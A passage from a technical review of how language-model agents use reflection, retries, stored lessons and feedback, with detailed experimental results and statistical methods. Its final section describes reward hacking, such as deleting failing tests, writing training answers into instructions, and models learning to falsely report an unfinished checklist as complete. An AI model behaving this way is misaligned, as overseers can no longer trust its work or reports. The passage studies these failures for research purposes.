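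Majority voting samples several independent answers and returns the most common one, so it needs no evaluator. If a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, a vote among three samples is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting raises a p of 0.8 to 0.90 but lowers a p of 0.4 to 0.35. Three attempts with a reliable evaluator would reach 0.99 and 0.78. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be more common than any other.

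Voting over several answers works well on problems that a model usually solves. On the GSM8K maths problems, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. On Stechly and colleagues' harder problems, a vote over 15 answers solved 6 Game of 24 puzzles instead of 5, and 14 graph problems instead of 16. Voting also fails on tasks such as writing a program or operating a website, where two good attempts rarely look the same.

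Voting can use any number of answers, so it gives a fair baseline for methods that critique and revise. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism makes seven model calls, so *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) argues that it should be compared with a vote over seven answers. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, both Self-Refine and Reflexion did worse than voting with the same number of tokens. Larger models may write better criticism. Longer chains of revision don't seem to help, though. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a model revised its answers to one set of questions up to five times, and almost all the benefit came from the first revision. A model that revises without any guidance also improves over several turns, so *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

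Voting looks less attractive when each vote requires a whole trajectory of searches. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared a single attempt, a vote over three attempts, and a version of Reflexion with up to seven trials, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only Reflexion had access to the answer key, which it used to decide when to stop.

| Accuracy, with tokens per task | One attempt | Vote over three | Reflexion with answer key |
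|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 38.3% (9,200) | 44.4% (27,800) | 46.0% (46,600) |
| FEVER | 62.2% (3,500) | 63.3% (10,800) | 78.4% (18,700) |
| GSM8K | 75.7% (3,700) | 79.2% (11,400) | 84.7% (5,700) |

On HotPotQA, voting came within two points of Reflexion while using about 60% as many tokens and no answer key, although it needed a model to group answers that differed only in wording. On FEVER, voting hardly helped, while Reflexion gained 16 points. But FEVER has only three possible labels, so an agent that tries a new label after each rejection must be right by the third trial. Retrying without memory but with the same answer key would have had much of that advantage, and Simhadri didn't test it.

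## Whether the content of the lesson matters

Adding a lesson to an agent's prompt before it retries also makes the prompt longer, usually adds a heading that introduces it as useful experience, and often reveals that an earlier attempt failed. Any of these could change the result, whatever the lesson says. To test whether the content matters, researchers can keep the procedure the same and change only the lesson's text, much as medical researchers give some patients a placebo that looks like the drug but lacks the active ingredient.

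### Replacing lessons with nonsense

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran the broadest experiment of this kind. (The first author is Weixiang Zhao, while ExpeL comes from a different group, whose first author is Andrew Zhao.) They tested ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a system in which several agents share one store. The experiments covered 13 models and nine benchmarks. The researchers altered the stored trajectories and the distilled lessons separately:

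| Change | Trajectories | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The whole section disappears | The whole section disappears |
| Empty | The heading stays, with nothing under it | The heading stays, with nothing under it |
| Shuffled | The steps appear in random order | Not used |
| Corrupted | Not used | Error markers replace some of the words |
| Irrelevant | Trajectories from unrelated tasks | Statements like "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
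| Filler | Not used | Asterisks, dollar signs and other symbols |

If the agent's results change when the text changes, the researchers call the agent faithful to its experience.

Altering the trajectories often reduced success sharply. With G-Memory running on Qwen3-235B, success on ALFWorld fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when irrelevant trajectories replaced the ones supplied as examples. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the agents' own earlier trajectories cut success from 75.4% to 47.0%. Altering the lessons usually had little effect. Qwen3-235B still solved 77.6% of the ALFWorld tasks when its lessons contained only symbols. With ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on HotPotQA with its real lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones.

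Part of this contrast may come from the kind of damage. In one irrelevant trajectory printed in the paper, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that copies this example could easily do worse than one with no example, whereas a remark about art is harmless. But emptying or removing the trajectories also lowered scores on most tasks, so the real trajectories must have been helping.

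In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, the lessons may be redundant because the agent also sees past attempts that contain much of the same information. ReasoningBank is a better test because it shows the agent only lessons. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, the success rate fell on all four kinds of WebArena site they tested. When they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant statements or symbols, it fell slightly or rose. The main model in this test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and results were similar for Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

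### Three proposed causes

The first cause they propose is that many lessons are too vague or don't fit the task. They looked at WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three groups. In the first, the lesson distracted the agent from what the user wanted. In the second, the agent trusted a lesson about how the site works instead of looking at the page. In the third, it jumped to a conclusion. Distraction accounted for 61% to 87% of these failures with the two Qwen3 models, depending on the site, and 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

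In one case, a user asks for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with lessons types the query but never submits it, then reads the unrelated products already on the page. It follows a lesson about what to do when a search finds nothing and tells the user there are no Anker chargers. The agent without lessons presses Enter and finds chargers from $8.99 to $59.99.

Another case is less convincing. The user asks what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent has a lesson against opening an order if the total is already visible, so it reports a total of $2,126.32 from the list of orders, and the evaluator marks this as a failure. The agent without lessons opens a different order and reports $365.42, which the evaluator accepts. But another example in the same appendix shows that the $365.42 order was placed in May 2023, so nobody can have cancelled it in 2022. The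 ReasoningBank experiments used a model to label outcomes, and its mistakes may have affected the failure counts too.

The second cause is that the model's internal processing favours other parts of the prompt. The researchers estimated each part's influence on the output using gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if the input changed slightly. Lessons scored low at every layer of the network, old trajectories scored higher, and the current trajectory dominated the later layers. However, they took these measurements just before the agent's final action. A lesson about where to start looking would have affected the agent's actions many steps earlier, so by then its influence would be visible only in the current trajectory.

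The third cause is that some tasks don't require experience. Models already know a lot of what HotPotQA and similar benchmarks ask about, so neither kind of memory helps much. On two other sets of questions that require combining several facts, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B scored 62% and 48% with its memory intact. With either the trajectories or the lessons altered, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second. Each set had only 100 questions, so an effect of several points could easily go undetected.

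### Does insensitivity mean the content does nothing?

The charger case shows that the agents sometimes follow their lessons closely. If lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, replacing them with nonsense removes both effects and may leave the average unchanged, even though the agents were using the lessons. Checking this would require counting gains and regressions separately, as Lee and colleagues did for other memory methods.

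The corrupted lessons are also a weak test. In the paper's example, error markers replace a handful of words, but the advice to look up an exact name to avoid confusing two people is still easy to read. A model that follows the damaged version is still using the lesson's content. The irrelevant statements and the symbols are much better tests because they leave the model no advice to follow.

Sample size limits what the ReasoningBank test can detect. Each kind of site had between 106 and 187 tasks, so with a success rate near 45%, each score has a standard error of about four to five points. ReasoningBank's whole gain on WebArena was about five to eight points in the original experiments. Combining all four sites gives 584 tasks and reduces the standard error to about two points, and four models showed the same pattern. The test could therefore have missed a small benefit from the wording,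 but probably not a large one.

The instructions around the lessons may help on their own, which could explain why removing the lessons hurt more than replacing them. ReasoningBank tells the agent to state at each step whether it will use its lessons, which may make it think more carefully even when the lessons are useless. This would match the Dynamic Cheatsheet results on competition maths, where much of the gain came from the instructions alone. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the instructions separately.

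Success rates can also hide changes in behaviour. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced an agent's summary of its situation with invented, irrelevant details. In each of 20 runs, the agent made between 3 and 23 more calls to retrieve information, while the number of calls that carried out the work stayed the same. The agent had noticed the change and spent effort checking.

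### Letting the agent ask for lessons

The same group followed up with ExpWeaver, described in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent sees stored experience only when it asks for it by adding a marker to its written reasoning. ExpWeaver doesn't change how the system writes or stores the experience. Across four memory systems and seven models, it did better in nearly all settings than showing experience once at the start or at every step.

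To test whether the content mattered, the researchers let the agent ask as usual but returned nothing. In another version, they supplied real experience at random steps, about as often as the agent would have asked. These are the scores with ReasoningBank, averaged over three runs:

| Model and benchmark | Real lessons on request | Nothing on request | Real lessons at random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
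| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.7 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HotPotQA | 45.3 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ALFWorld | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, WebShop | 53.3 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, HotPotQA | 55.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 |

Models did better when their requests returned real lessons than when they returned nothing, in all six rows and by about three points on average. The same was true in all six comparisons with G-Memory, although G-Memory stores trajectories as well as lessons. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but it is probably not chance that all twelve point the same way. The earlier experiment could have missed an effect of about this size.

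Giving lessons at random steps did worse than returning nothing when the agent requested a lesson in five of the six rows. Relevant advice at the wrong moment may distract the agent, or the interruption itself may do harm. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no version that returns nothing at random steps.

Stronger models rarely asked for lessons. With ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2 asked so seldom that its average number of requests rounds to zero on all three benchmarks. Any gain ExpWeaver had over the other strategies with that model must therefore have come from leaving the lessons out or from the changed instructions. On ALFWorld, the agents asked mostly at the first step and again when a search kept failing, which fits the idea that a lesson helps most when the agent doesn't know what to do next.

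### A placebo for code repair

Feedback on the agent's own failed attempt should be more useful than a lesson from another task. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested this with small coding models on 378 Python problems from a stricter version of MBPP. When a program failed, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. In the first, it saw only the original problem. In the second, it saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect, with no further detail. In the third, it saw the failed program and the test output. In the fourth, it also had to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

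| Model size | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The test output included the failing input, the expected value and the value the program had returned, yet it added between 0 and 2.6 points over the bare notice, and none of these differences was significant. Compared with a single attempt, the smallest model seems to gain 12.2 points from test output, but it gains about six points more from fresh attempts.

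Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model shown its failed program tends to write nearly the same program again. This happened in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Reflection reduced the copying somewhat but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as fresh attempts. A second family of models showed the same pattern. Across both families, the harm was largest for the models with the weakest first attempts, which makes sense if it comes from sticking to a bad start.

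Adding solved examples from other problems had no measurable effect, whether Verma chose them at random or by similarity. The prompt already specified the answer format, so the examples added little information. These models are very small by current standards, and the penalty had nearly disappeared at seven billion parameters. Larger models may also make better use of test output.

### Feedback from the same model and from a better one

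*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, by Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, compares sources of feedback on a larger scale. A student model attempts a problem up to ten times, and a program checks each answer. After a wrong answer, a teacher model explains the most important mistake without revealing the solution. The study tests every student-teacher combination of thirteen open models.

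The problems came from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), Codeforces (competitive programming), Linguini (language puzzles that require working out unfamiliar rules) and ARC-AGI1, an early version of the grid puzzles described above. In the unguided condition, the student saw its last answer and a request to correct it. In the self-feedback condition, the same model played both student and teacher. In the best-teacher condition, each student had whichever teacher gave it the highest score. The table gives the share of problems solved within ten attempts, and then the points gained since the first attempt:

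| Benchmark | Unguided revision | Self-feedback | Best teacher | Gain, unguided | Gain, self-feedback | Gain, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Self-feedback added less than five points to the final score on the first three benchmarks and 8.7 on ARC-AGI1. Without one student, Gemma 4 31B, the ARC-AGI1 lead is about five points. That student's first attempts, made before it received any feedback, solved about 10% of the puzzles in the unguided run and 53% in the self-feedback run, so something else must have differed between the runs.

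The teachers also saw test results on Codeforces and, on ARC-AGI1, a comparison between the student's grid and the hidden solution. The unguided student saw neither, so self-feedback could have helped on these benchmarks by passing on this information, even if the model diagnosed nothing for itself. On the two benchmarks where the teachers had no extra information, self-feedback added 4.7 and 0.6 points.

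The averages combine students that responded very differently to self-feedback. On Omni-MATH, it raised the final score of Qwen3.5-9B from 34.4% to 62.9% but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, from 67.8% to 61.5%. Six of the 13 students did better with self-feedback, six did worse, and one did the same.

The best teacher added between 9.6 and 16.6 points over unguided revision. These gains are somewhat overstated because Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher after seeing the scores, and the highest of 13 noisy scores tends to be partly luck. But luck is unlikely to explain why the same model, Gemma 4 26B, was the best teacher for ten of the 13 students on Omni-MATH. The unguided baseline may also be weak, because the student still saw its failed answer, and Verma's results suggest that small models would have done better starting over without it.

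In one transcript, the student has to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross to solve an ARC-AGI1 puzzle. It works out the cross but flips two of the copies instead of rotating them. The teacher states the correct rotation for all four copies, and the student solves the puzzle on its next attempt. The feedback doesn't include the finished grid, but it gives the entire rule that the student missed.

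Giving teachers from the Gemma 4 family the correct answers to the Linguini puzzles raised the share their students solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. On Omni-MATH and Codeforces, answers or reference solutions helped much less, perhaps because the teachers could already work out most of what they needed.

The choice of student explained 80% to 96% of the variation in gains across student-teacher pairs, and the choice of teacher explained 1% to 13%. Much of the student's effect comes from the range of students tested, some of which had only one billion parameters and barely improved with any teacher. For a given student, the best teacher still beat the worst by 9 to 16 points on average. In 30% to 41% of comparisons, the teacher that solved fewer problems on its own first attempt helped the student more.

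### From "try again" to a worked solution

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, varied how much information a reflection gives the model. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams. After each wrong answer, they gave the model the correct answer and asked it to write several kinds of reflection, from a list of keywords describing its errors to a full worked solution. They then deleted the correct answer wherever it appeared in the reflections before the model tried the question again.

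The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with each kind of reflection. The last column gives the accuracy gain over a bare retry, averaged over all nine models. In a bare retry, the model is told only that its first answer was wrong.

| What the model sees on its second attempt | GPT-4 | Average lead over a bare retry |
|---|---|---|
| Only that its first answer was wrong | 82.7% | – |
| Keywords for its errors | 83.2% | 1.6 points |
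| General advice | 84.0% | 2.0 points |
| Step-by-step instructions | 84.9% | 2.5 points |
| An explanation of the error | 87.6% | 6.5 points |
| A worked solution | 92.5% | 8.4 points |
| All of these | 93.2% | 10.0 points |
| All of these, with the answer left in | 97.1% | 18.0 points |

GPT-4 scored 78.6% on its first attempt. The bare retry corrected 41 of its 214 wrong answers, or 19%, about what random guessing among four or five options would achieve. Renze and Guven report that every kind of reflection improved significantly on the first attempt, but the models retried only questions they had got wrong, so no score could fall. The comparison with the bare retry is therefore more useful.

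By that measure, the more a reflection revealed about the solution, the more it helped. General advice that could apply to other questions added only two points on average, and most of that gain came from Llama 2 70B.

Explanations and worked solutions added more, but the model wrote them knowing the correct answer, and they can still lead to it after the answer itself is deleted. In the paper's sample question, the model has to multiply the number of letters in "Ames" by the number in "Iowa". If the software deletes 16 from the worked solution, the instruction to multiply 4 by 4 remains. These results are good evidence that a model can use a correct hint, but a Reflexion agent has to find the hint itself.

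### Mistakes without explanations

Explaining a mistake to a model may be unnecessary if the prompt shows both the mistake and the right answer. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight worked examples before each maths task. One version of the prompt contained only correct solutions, another put a wrong solution before each correct one, and a third also added GPT-4's explanation of each error.

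In one example, a box holds four bags of 20 cookies, each cookie has 20 calories, and the question is how many calories the box contains. The wrong solution divides the calories in a bag by the number of bags and gets 100. The correct one multiplies them and gets 1,600. The explanation is that the wrong solution should have multiplied, which a model can work out by comparing the two.

The version without explanations beat the version with them in 88% of the combinations of model, task and dataset. The tasks included solving new problems, judging solutions and correcting wrong ones. Leaving out the explanations raised scores by an average of 1.9 points on new problems and 2.2 points on correcting wrong solutions, where one would expect explanations to help most.

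The researchers also checked whether the wrong solutions helped only by making the prompt longer. They added six more correct examples to the prompt without wrong solutions, which made the two prompts about the same length. The prompt with wrong solutions still did better in over 80% of cases, so the content of the mistakes seems to have mattered. The test would have been stronger if it had included a prompt that paired each question with a wrong solution to a different question.

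To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had four people rate, from 0 to 2, the explanations that the models wrote while judging new solutions. The average rating was 0.68 when the prompts contained only correct solutions, 0.98 when they also contained wrong ones, and 1.01 when they contained explanations as well. Adding explanations to the prompts therefore made little difference to how well the models explained errors.

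This result supports storing a failed attempt next to a successful one, as ExpeL does when it writes its rules. It is less relevant to Reflexion, which has no correct solution to compare with when it writes a note. The mistakes also came from older, weaker models working on short maths problems, where the difference between two solutions is easy to see. Two thirty-step trajectories may differ in almost every step, so an explanation could be more useful there.

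### Where content has been shown to help

The clearest benefit comes from text containing facts the agent needs and can't see anywhere else. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes agents that learn to save notes in files during long tasks, because the software replaces the contents of their prompt partway through. At the first replacement, the researchers split each run into three copies. One continued with the agent's real notes, one with blank files, and one with notes of similar length from another task in the same environment.

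Replacing the agents' notes with blank files lowered the success rate by 14.1 points on average, and replacing them with another task's notes lowered it by 11.5. Both replacements lowered the rate in all four environments, and blank files lowered it by 29.4 points in the shopping environment. Notes from the wrong task were almost as bad as none, so the benefit can't have come from the length or format of the text. The agents had written these notes to continue an unfinished attempt, not to explain a failed one, but the result shows that replacing notes in this way can reveal whether their content is useful.

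Reflexion's note about the desk lamp probably helped in the same way. Many failed trials reveal nothing so specific, which may be one reason Reflexion beat plain retries in only four of the six settings Bai and colleagues tested. WikiTrace improved further when agents could open the runs behind their lessons, perhaps because the lessons had left out details the agents needed.

The evidence for general lessons from other tasks is weaker. In the ReasoningBank experiments, they added about three points when supplied on request, but when they were always in the prompt, irrelevant statements often did as well. In Edy and colleagues' experiments, five random lessons gave agents most of the benefit of five well-chosen ones, although the random lessons all came from a store built for the same apps. Notes from earlier attempts at the same task need a similar test. None of these experiments replaced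 Reflexion's notes on ALFWorld, where its reported gain was largest, with notes of the same length from a different task.

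## How to test where a gain comes from

A gain after reflection can come from the extra attempts, from telling the model that its first attempt failed, from adding text to the prompt, whatever its content, or from the content of the reflection. An experimenter can separate these causes by running several versions of the agent on the same tasks and changing one thing at a time.

### Lessons about the same task

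| Condition | What the agent sees on a new trial | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | There is no new trial | – | – |
| Memory-free retry | The task | One trial | Extra attempts |
| Last trajectory | The task and the record of the failed trial | Memory-free retry | Knowing about the failure and seeing what happened |
| Own reflection | The task and the model's note | Last trajectory | Turning the record into a lesson |
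| Irrelevant or filler text | The task and a text as long as the note, under the same heading | Own reflection | What the note says |
| Lesson from a stronger source | The task and a note from a better model or a person | Own reflection | What a better diagnosis would add |

Every condition needs the same step limit, evaluator and stopping rule. The experimenter should also choose the retry temperature on separate tasks, since retries at a low temperature often repeat the same failure. The experimenter must also report the retry score separately from the reflection scores. Weatherhead and colleagues, for example, report a pass rate after reflection that is an average over four strategies, including a plain retry.

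*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method that trains models on pairs of attempts, includes a last-trajectory control that replaces the reflection with the raw first attempt and a generic instruction to improve. Models learned more slowly and finished with lower rewards under this control, so the reflection helped beyond what the raw attempt provided. But including a failed attempt in the prompt can also hurt performance, as it did with Verma's small coding models. A reflection could therefore do better than the raw attempt but worse than a retry with no memory, so an experimenter should report both comparisons.

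When Zhao and colleagues tested nonsense lessons, they kept the heading that described the text as experience from a similar task. This is sensible because the heading may have an effect of its own. But their printed examples have only two short lines under the heading, so a stricter test would lengthen the nonsense to match the real lesson's token count.

A reflection from a different task is another good control, because it has the same style as a relevant one and also admits a failure. But it can mislead the agent, for example by sending it to look for a tomato when the task is about a mug. It helps to run this control alongside one with meaningless symbols, because if the agent does worse with the unrelated reflection, it is evidently following its notes.

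Notes from a stronger source show whether better notes would help. If they do, the model's own diagnosis is the weak point, and if they don't, the agent may be unable to act on advice. The notes must not give away the answer, so *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* includes an audit in which a separate model checked the teachers' messages for leaks. It flagged at most 5% of them. But a student could receive nine messages on one problem, and if leaks were independent, a 5% rate would put at least one leak in 37% of nine-message conversations.

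### Lessons for new tasks

When each test task gets only one trial, the first control is to rerun the tasks without memory, which shows how much gain and regression occur by chance alone.

The next control gives the agent lessons from other tasks. Lessons drawn at random from the same store test whether retrieval matters, and lessons from an unrelated environment test whether the content matters. One random draw may be unusually good or bad, so *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of persistent agent memory, repeats its random baseline with five seeds and averages the results for each case.

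Each method should also get equal resources for building its store. Lee and colleagues built every store from the same training runs and gave the earlier methods extra passes over them. If one method needs extra attempts at training tasks, the other methods should get as many. The cost per task is B/n + c, where B is the cost of building the store, n is the number of tasks that use it, and c is the cost of running one task. The $110 that Edy and colleagues spent on their store adds $1.10 per task over 100 tasks and about a cent over 10,000.

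Finally, the stored lessons must not contain test answers. "The customer's first purchase was in March" can raise a score without teaching the agent anything about finding purchases. Three checks can catch this:

- Put all tasks that share a template, customer or room on the same side of the split between training and test tasks.
- Search the lessons for the test answers.
- Ask the model the test questions with the lessons in its prompt but no access to the environment. If the lessons raise its score here, they probably contain answers.

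### Equal trials, tokens and money

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, describe three ways to measure a budget. One is the number of calls to the model. The other two depend on the number of input tokens, n_I, and output tokens, n_O:

tokens = n_I + n_O

money = α₁n_I + α₂n_O,

where α₁ and α₂ are the prices per token.

For agents, the number of trials is the easiest budget to match, but methods given the same number of trials can still differ greatly in other budgets, such as tokens. When Bai and colleagues matched trials on WebShop, Reflexion with GPT-5.4 nano made 1.7 times as many model calls as retry and used 3.6 times as many tokens. Much of the difference in tokens is presumably input, because the software resends the notes at every step. Input tokens usually cost less than output tokens, so the difference in cost may be smaller.

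Wang and colleagues allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Majority voting generally beat Reflexion at the same budget, and on HotPotQA it did about as well as the more complex methods. They used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals, so small differences could be due to chance.

Methods under the same cap can still use different amounts of it. *Sample More, Reflect Less* accounts for this by sampling 16 answers per question and calculating the accuracy and token use of a vote over any number of them. This gives a curve of accuracy against tokens, and the paper compares each method with the point on the curve that matches its token use. For example, a three-billion-parameter model that always reflected three times scored 83.3% on GSM8K at 1,956 tokens per question, while voting with the same number of tokens scored 88.6%. For agents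 with a reliable evaluator, the same kind of curve can show the success rate of retrying without memory against the tokens used so far.

A test should also record how often a method does what it is supposed to do. In the same study, a smaller model was supposed to reflect when it judged its own answer wrong, but it judged every answer correct and never reflected, so its score does not measure the effect of reflection.

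### A shared first trial

When each method runs its own first trial, differences between the first answers can look like gains from the method, as *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) shows. Sethi tested software that estimates how reliable a model's answer is and replaces doubtful answers. On 60 GSM8K problems, three versions of the software never replaced an answer, yet each solved one more problem than the plain model. Each version had requested its own first answer, and on one problem the model gave different answers to identical requests at temperature 0.

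The solution is to have all methods share the same first trial, as Bai and colleagues did. If runs stop at the first success, the methods' results can then differ only on tasks where that trial failed.

### The paired test

Because every method attempts the same tasks, an experimenter can compare outcomes task by task. Tasks that both methods solve, or both fail, don't favour either one. Let b be the number of tasks solved only with reflection, c the number solved only without it, and n = b + c. If reflection makes no difference, each of these n tasks is equally likely to fall on either side. The exact McNemar test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

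p = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where m is the larger of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. If b = c, p is 1.

In Bai and colleagues' ALFWorld rerun, the agent solved 15 tasks only with reflection and 13 only without it. If reflection did nothing, a split at least this uneven would occur about 85% of the time (p ≈ 0.85), because only a 14 to 14 split is more even, and its probability is C(28, 14)/2²⁸, or about 0.15. This doesn't prove that reflection did nothing, because the test can easily miss a small effect.

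A much smaller experiment can give a clear result if the changes mostly go one way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks in which a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success, so p = 2 × (9 + 1)/2⁹, or about 0.04.

If all n changes go the same way, p is 2/2ⁿ. Five changes give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a result needs at least six changes to pass the usual 5% threshold. In Sethi's experiment, the plain model had failed only four problems. Even if the software had corrected all four, p would have been 0.125, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit. Researchers can catch this problem by counting the failures in the first trial before running the rest of the experiment.

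The exact test is somewhat too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(n, b)/2ⁿ, from p. For a split of 15 against 13, this gives p = 0.71 instead of 0.85.

Three complications often come up:

- **Related tasks.** Ten versions of one login form are not ten independent tests. Bai and colleagues ran 640 series of attempts on MiniWoB but treated the 64 kinds of task as their units when testing for significance.
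- **Repeated runs.** With several runs per task, the experimenter can average the runs for each task and use a permutation test. This swaps the two methods' labels at random on each task, many times over, and counts how often the difference is as large as the real one.
- **Many comparisons.** Testing many methods makes a lucky result likely. The Holm correction compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, 15 of 36 comparisons had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Ten survived a correction within each combination of model and benchmark, and two survived a correction across all 36.

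### How many tasks a test needs

Let δ be the gain to detect and ψ the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two methods. For each task, the difference in outcome is 1, 0 or −1, with an average of δ and a variance of ψ − δ². Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the required number of tasks, which in this notation is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ψ − δ²) / δ².

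The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ. In the Bai and colleagues experiments, 21% of ALFWorld tasks had different outcomes with and without reflection, as did 22% of WebShop tasks with GPT-5.4 nano, so ψ = 0.20 is realistic. To detect an eight-point gain, the experimenter needs

N = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0064) / 0.0064 ≈ 237.

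A common variant of the formula gives 243, so about 240 tasks is a sensible target.

With 100 tasks, an eight-point gain would typically appear as 14 tasks solved only with reflection and 6 solved only without it. The exact test gives p = 0.12 for that split, so the experiment would fail to detect the gain more than half the time. 100 tasks give 80% power only for gains of about 12 points or more. Detecting a four-point gain would take about 970 tasks, more than WebArena contains.

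Sample-size calculators for two independent groups give the wrong number here because they ignore the pairing. For an increase from 50% to 58%, they give about 605 tasks per method. Some users try to account for the pairing by multiplying the result by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' outcomes. Kotawala shows that with several popular tools, this gives only about half the number of tasks needed. In one example, the correct number was 1,028, but the corrected result from three of the five tools was 515.

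### A checklist applied to WikiTrace

WikiTrace, a memory that links each lesson to the run it came from, raised Lee and colleagues' average score from 79.5 to 90.2. The table shows six questions applied to that result.

| Question | WikiTrace |
|---|---|
| Does the gain exceed what trying again achieves? | Yes. It recovered far more failed tasks than a rerun without memory did. |
| Does a control isolate the claimed cause? | Partly. The lessons-only agent also lacked the instruction to check lessons, and no agent received irrelevant lessons. |
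| Did the methods have equal budgets? | Mostly. All stores came from the same runs. At test time, WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much as lessons alone, and no agent spent that extra money on more attempts. |
| Could the lessons contain test answers? | Possibly in the retail benchmark, where some customers appear in both training and test tasks. |
| Did the method do what it was supposed to? | Yes. On the text-based benchmarks, the agent opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. |
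| Were there enough tasks? | For the overall gain, yes. The eight test sets have 76 to 134 tasks each, too few to establish a small lead on any one of them. |

The overlap between training and test tasks matters most to a developer who wants to use the method. On AppWorld, WikiTrace gained 14.1 points over no memory when the test tasks used apps from the training tasks, but only 3.1 points when they needed new apps. The second set also contained only the hardest tasks, which may explain part of the drop. On PlanCraft, the gain was 21 points for items that appeared in training and 25 points for new ones, so the lessons there were more general than particular recipes. On the retail benchmark, where a leak was most likely, the gain was only 1.4 points, or about one task in 76.

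## Effects on safety and on human checking

An evaluator usually measures only part of what a developer wants. If it only checks that every test passes, an agent can satisfy it by fixing the program or by deleting the test that fails. Researchers call the second approach *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. A method that revises an agent's stored lessons until the score rises will keep any lesson that raises it, including one that recommends gaming. Stored lessons can also make an agent less safe on unrelated tasks, even if they all come from harmless work. But people can read the lessons and remove bad ones.

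### Why retrying until success favours gaming

When an evaluator sometimes accepts wrong answers, retrying until one passes works worst on hard tasks. Gaming also accounts for a larger share of passes on harder tasks. For example, if an agent games the score in 1% of its trials and gaming always passes, then gaming accounts for about 2% of passes when honest attempts pass half the time, about 50% when they pass 1% of the time, and 100% when they never pass.

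Plain retries have this problem too, but reflection can make the agent more likely to try gaming the score. After each failure, the model has to explain why its attempt scored badly and what would score better. If no honest attempt can pass, the correct answer is a way to game the score. With cross-task memory, the system may then save that answer as a lesson.

*HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a mild version of this problem. Agents that revise their own instructions tend to write in the answers to their training tasks, which raises their training scores without making them more capable. The paper proposes a second agent that compares each revision with the failed training tasks and rejects it if it contains their answers.

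### Reflection and a false report

The best-known evidence that reflection leads to gaming comes from *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), which tested four OpenAI models of that year. In the main task, a user running an expensive experiment asks the model to confirm that the team completed a checklist beforehand. Some items that were the model's job are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. Reporting the checklist as complete earns a reward of 1, and an honest report earns −1. After each low score, the model reflects on how to improve and tries again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in the prompt.

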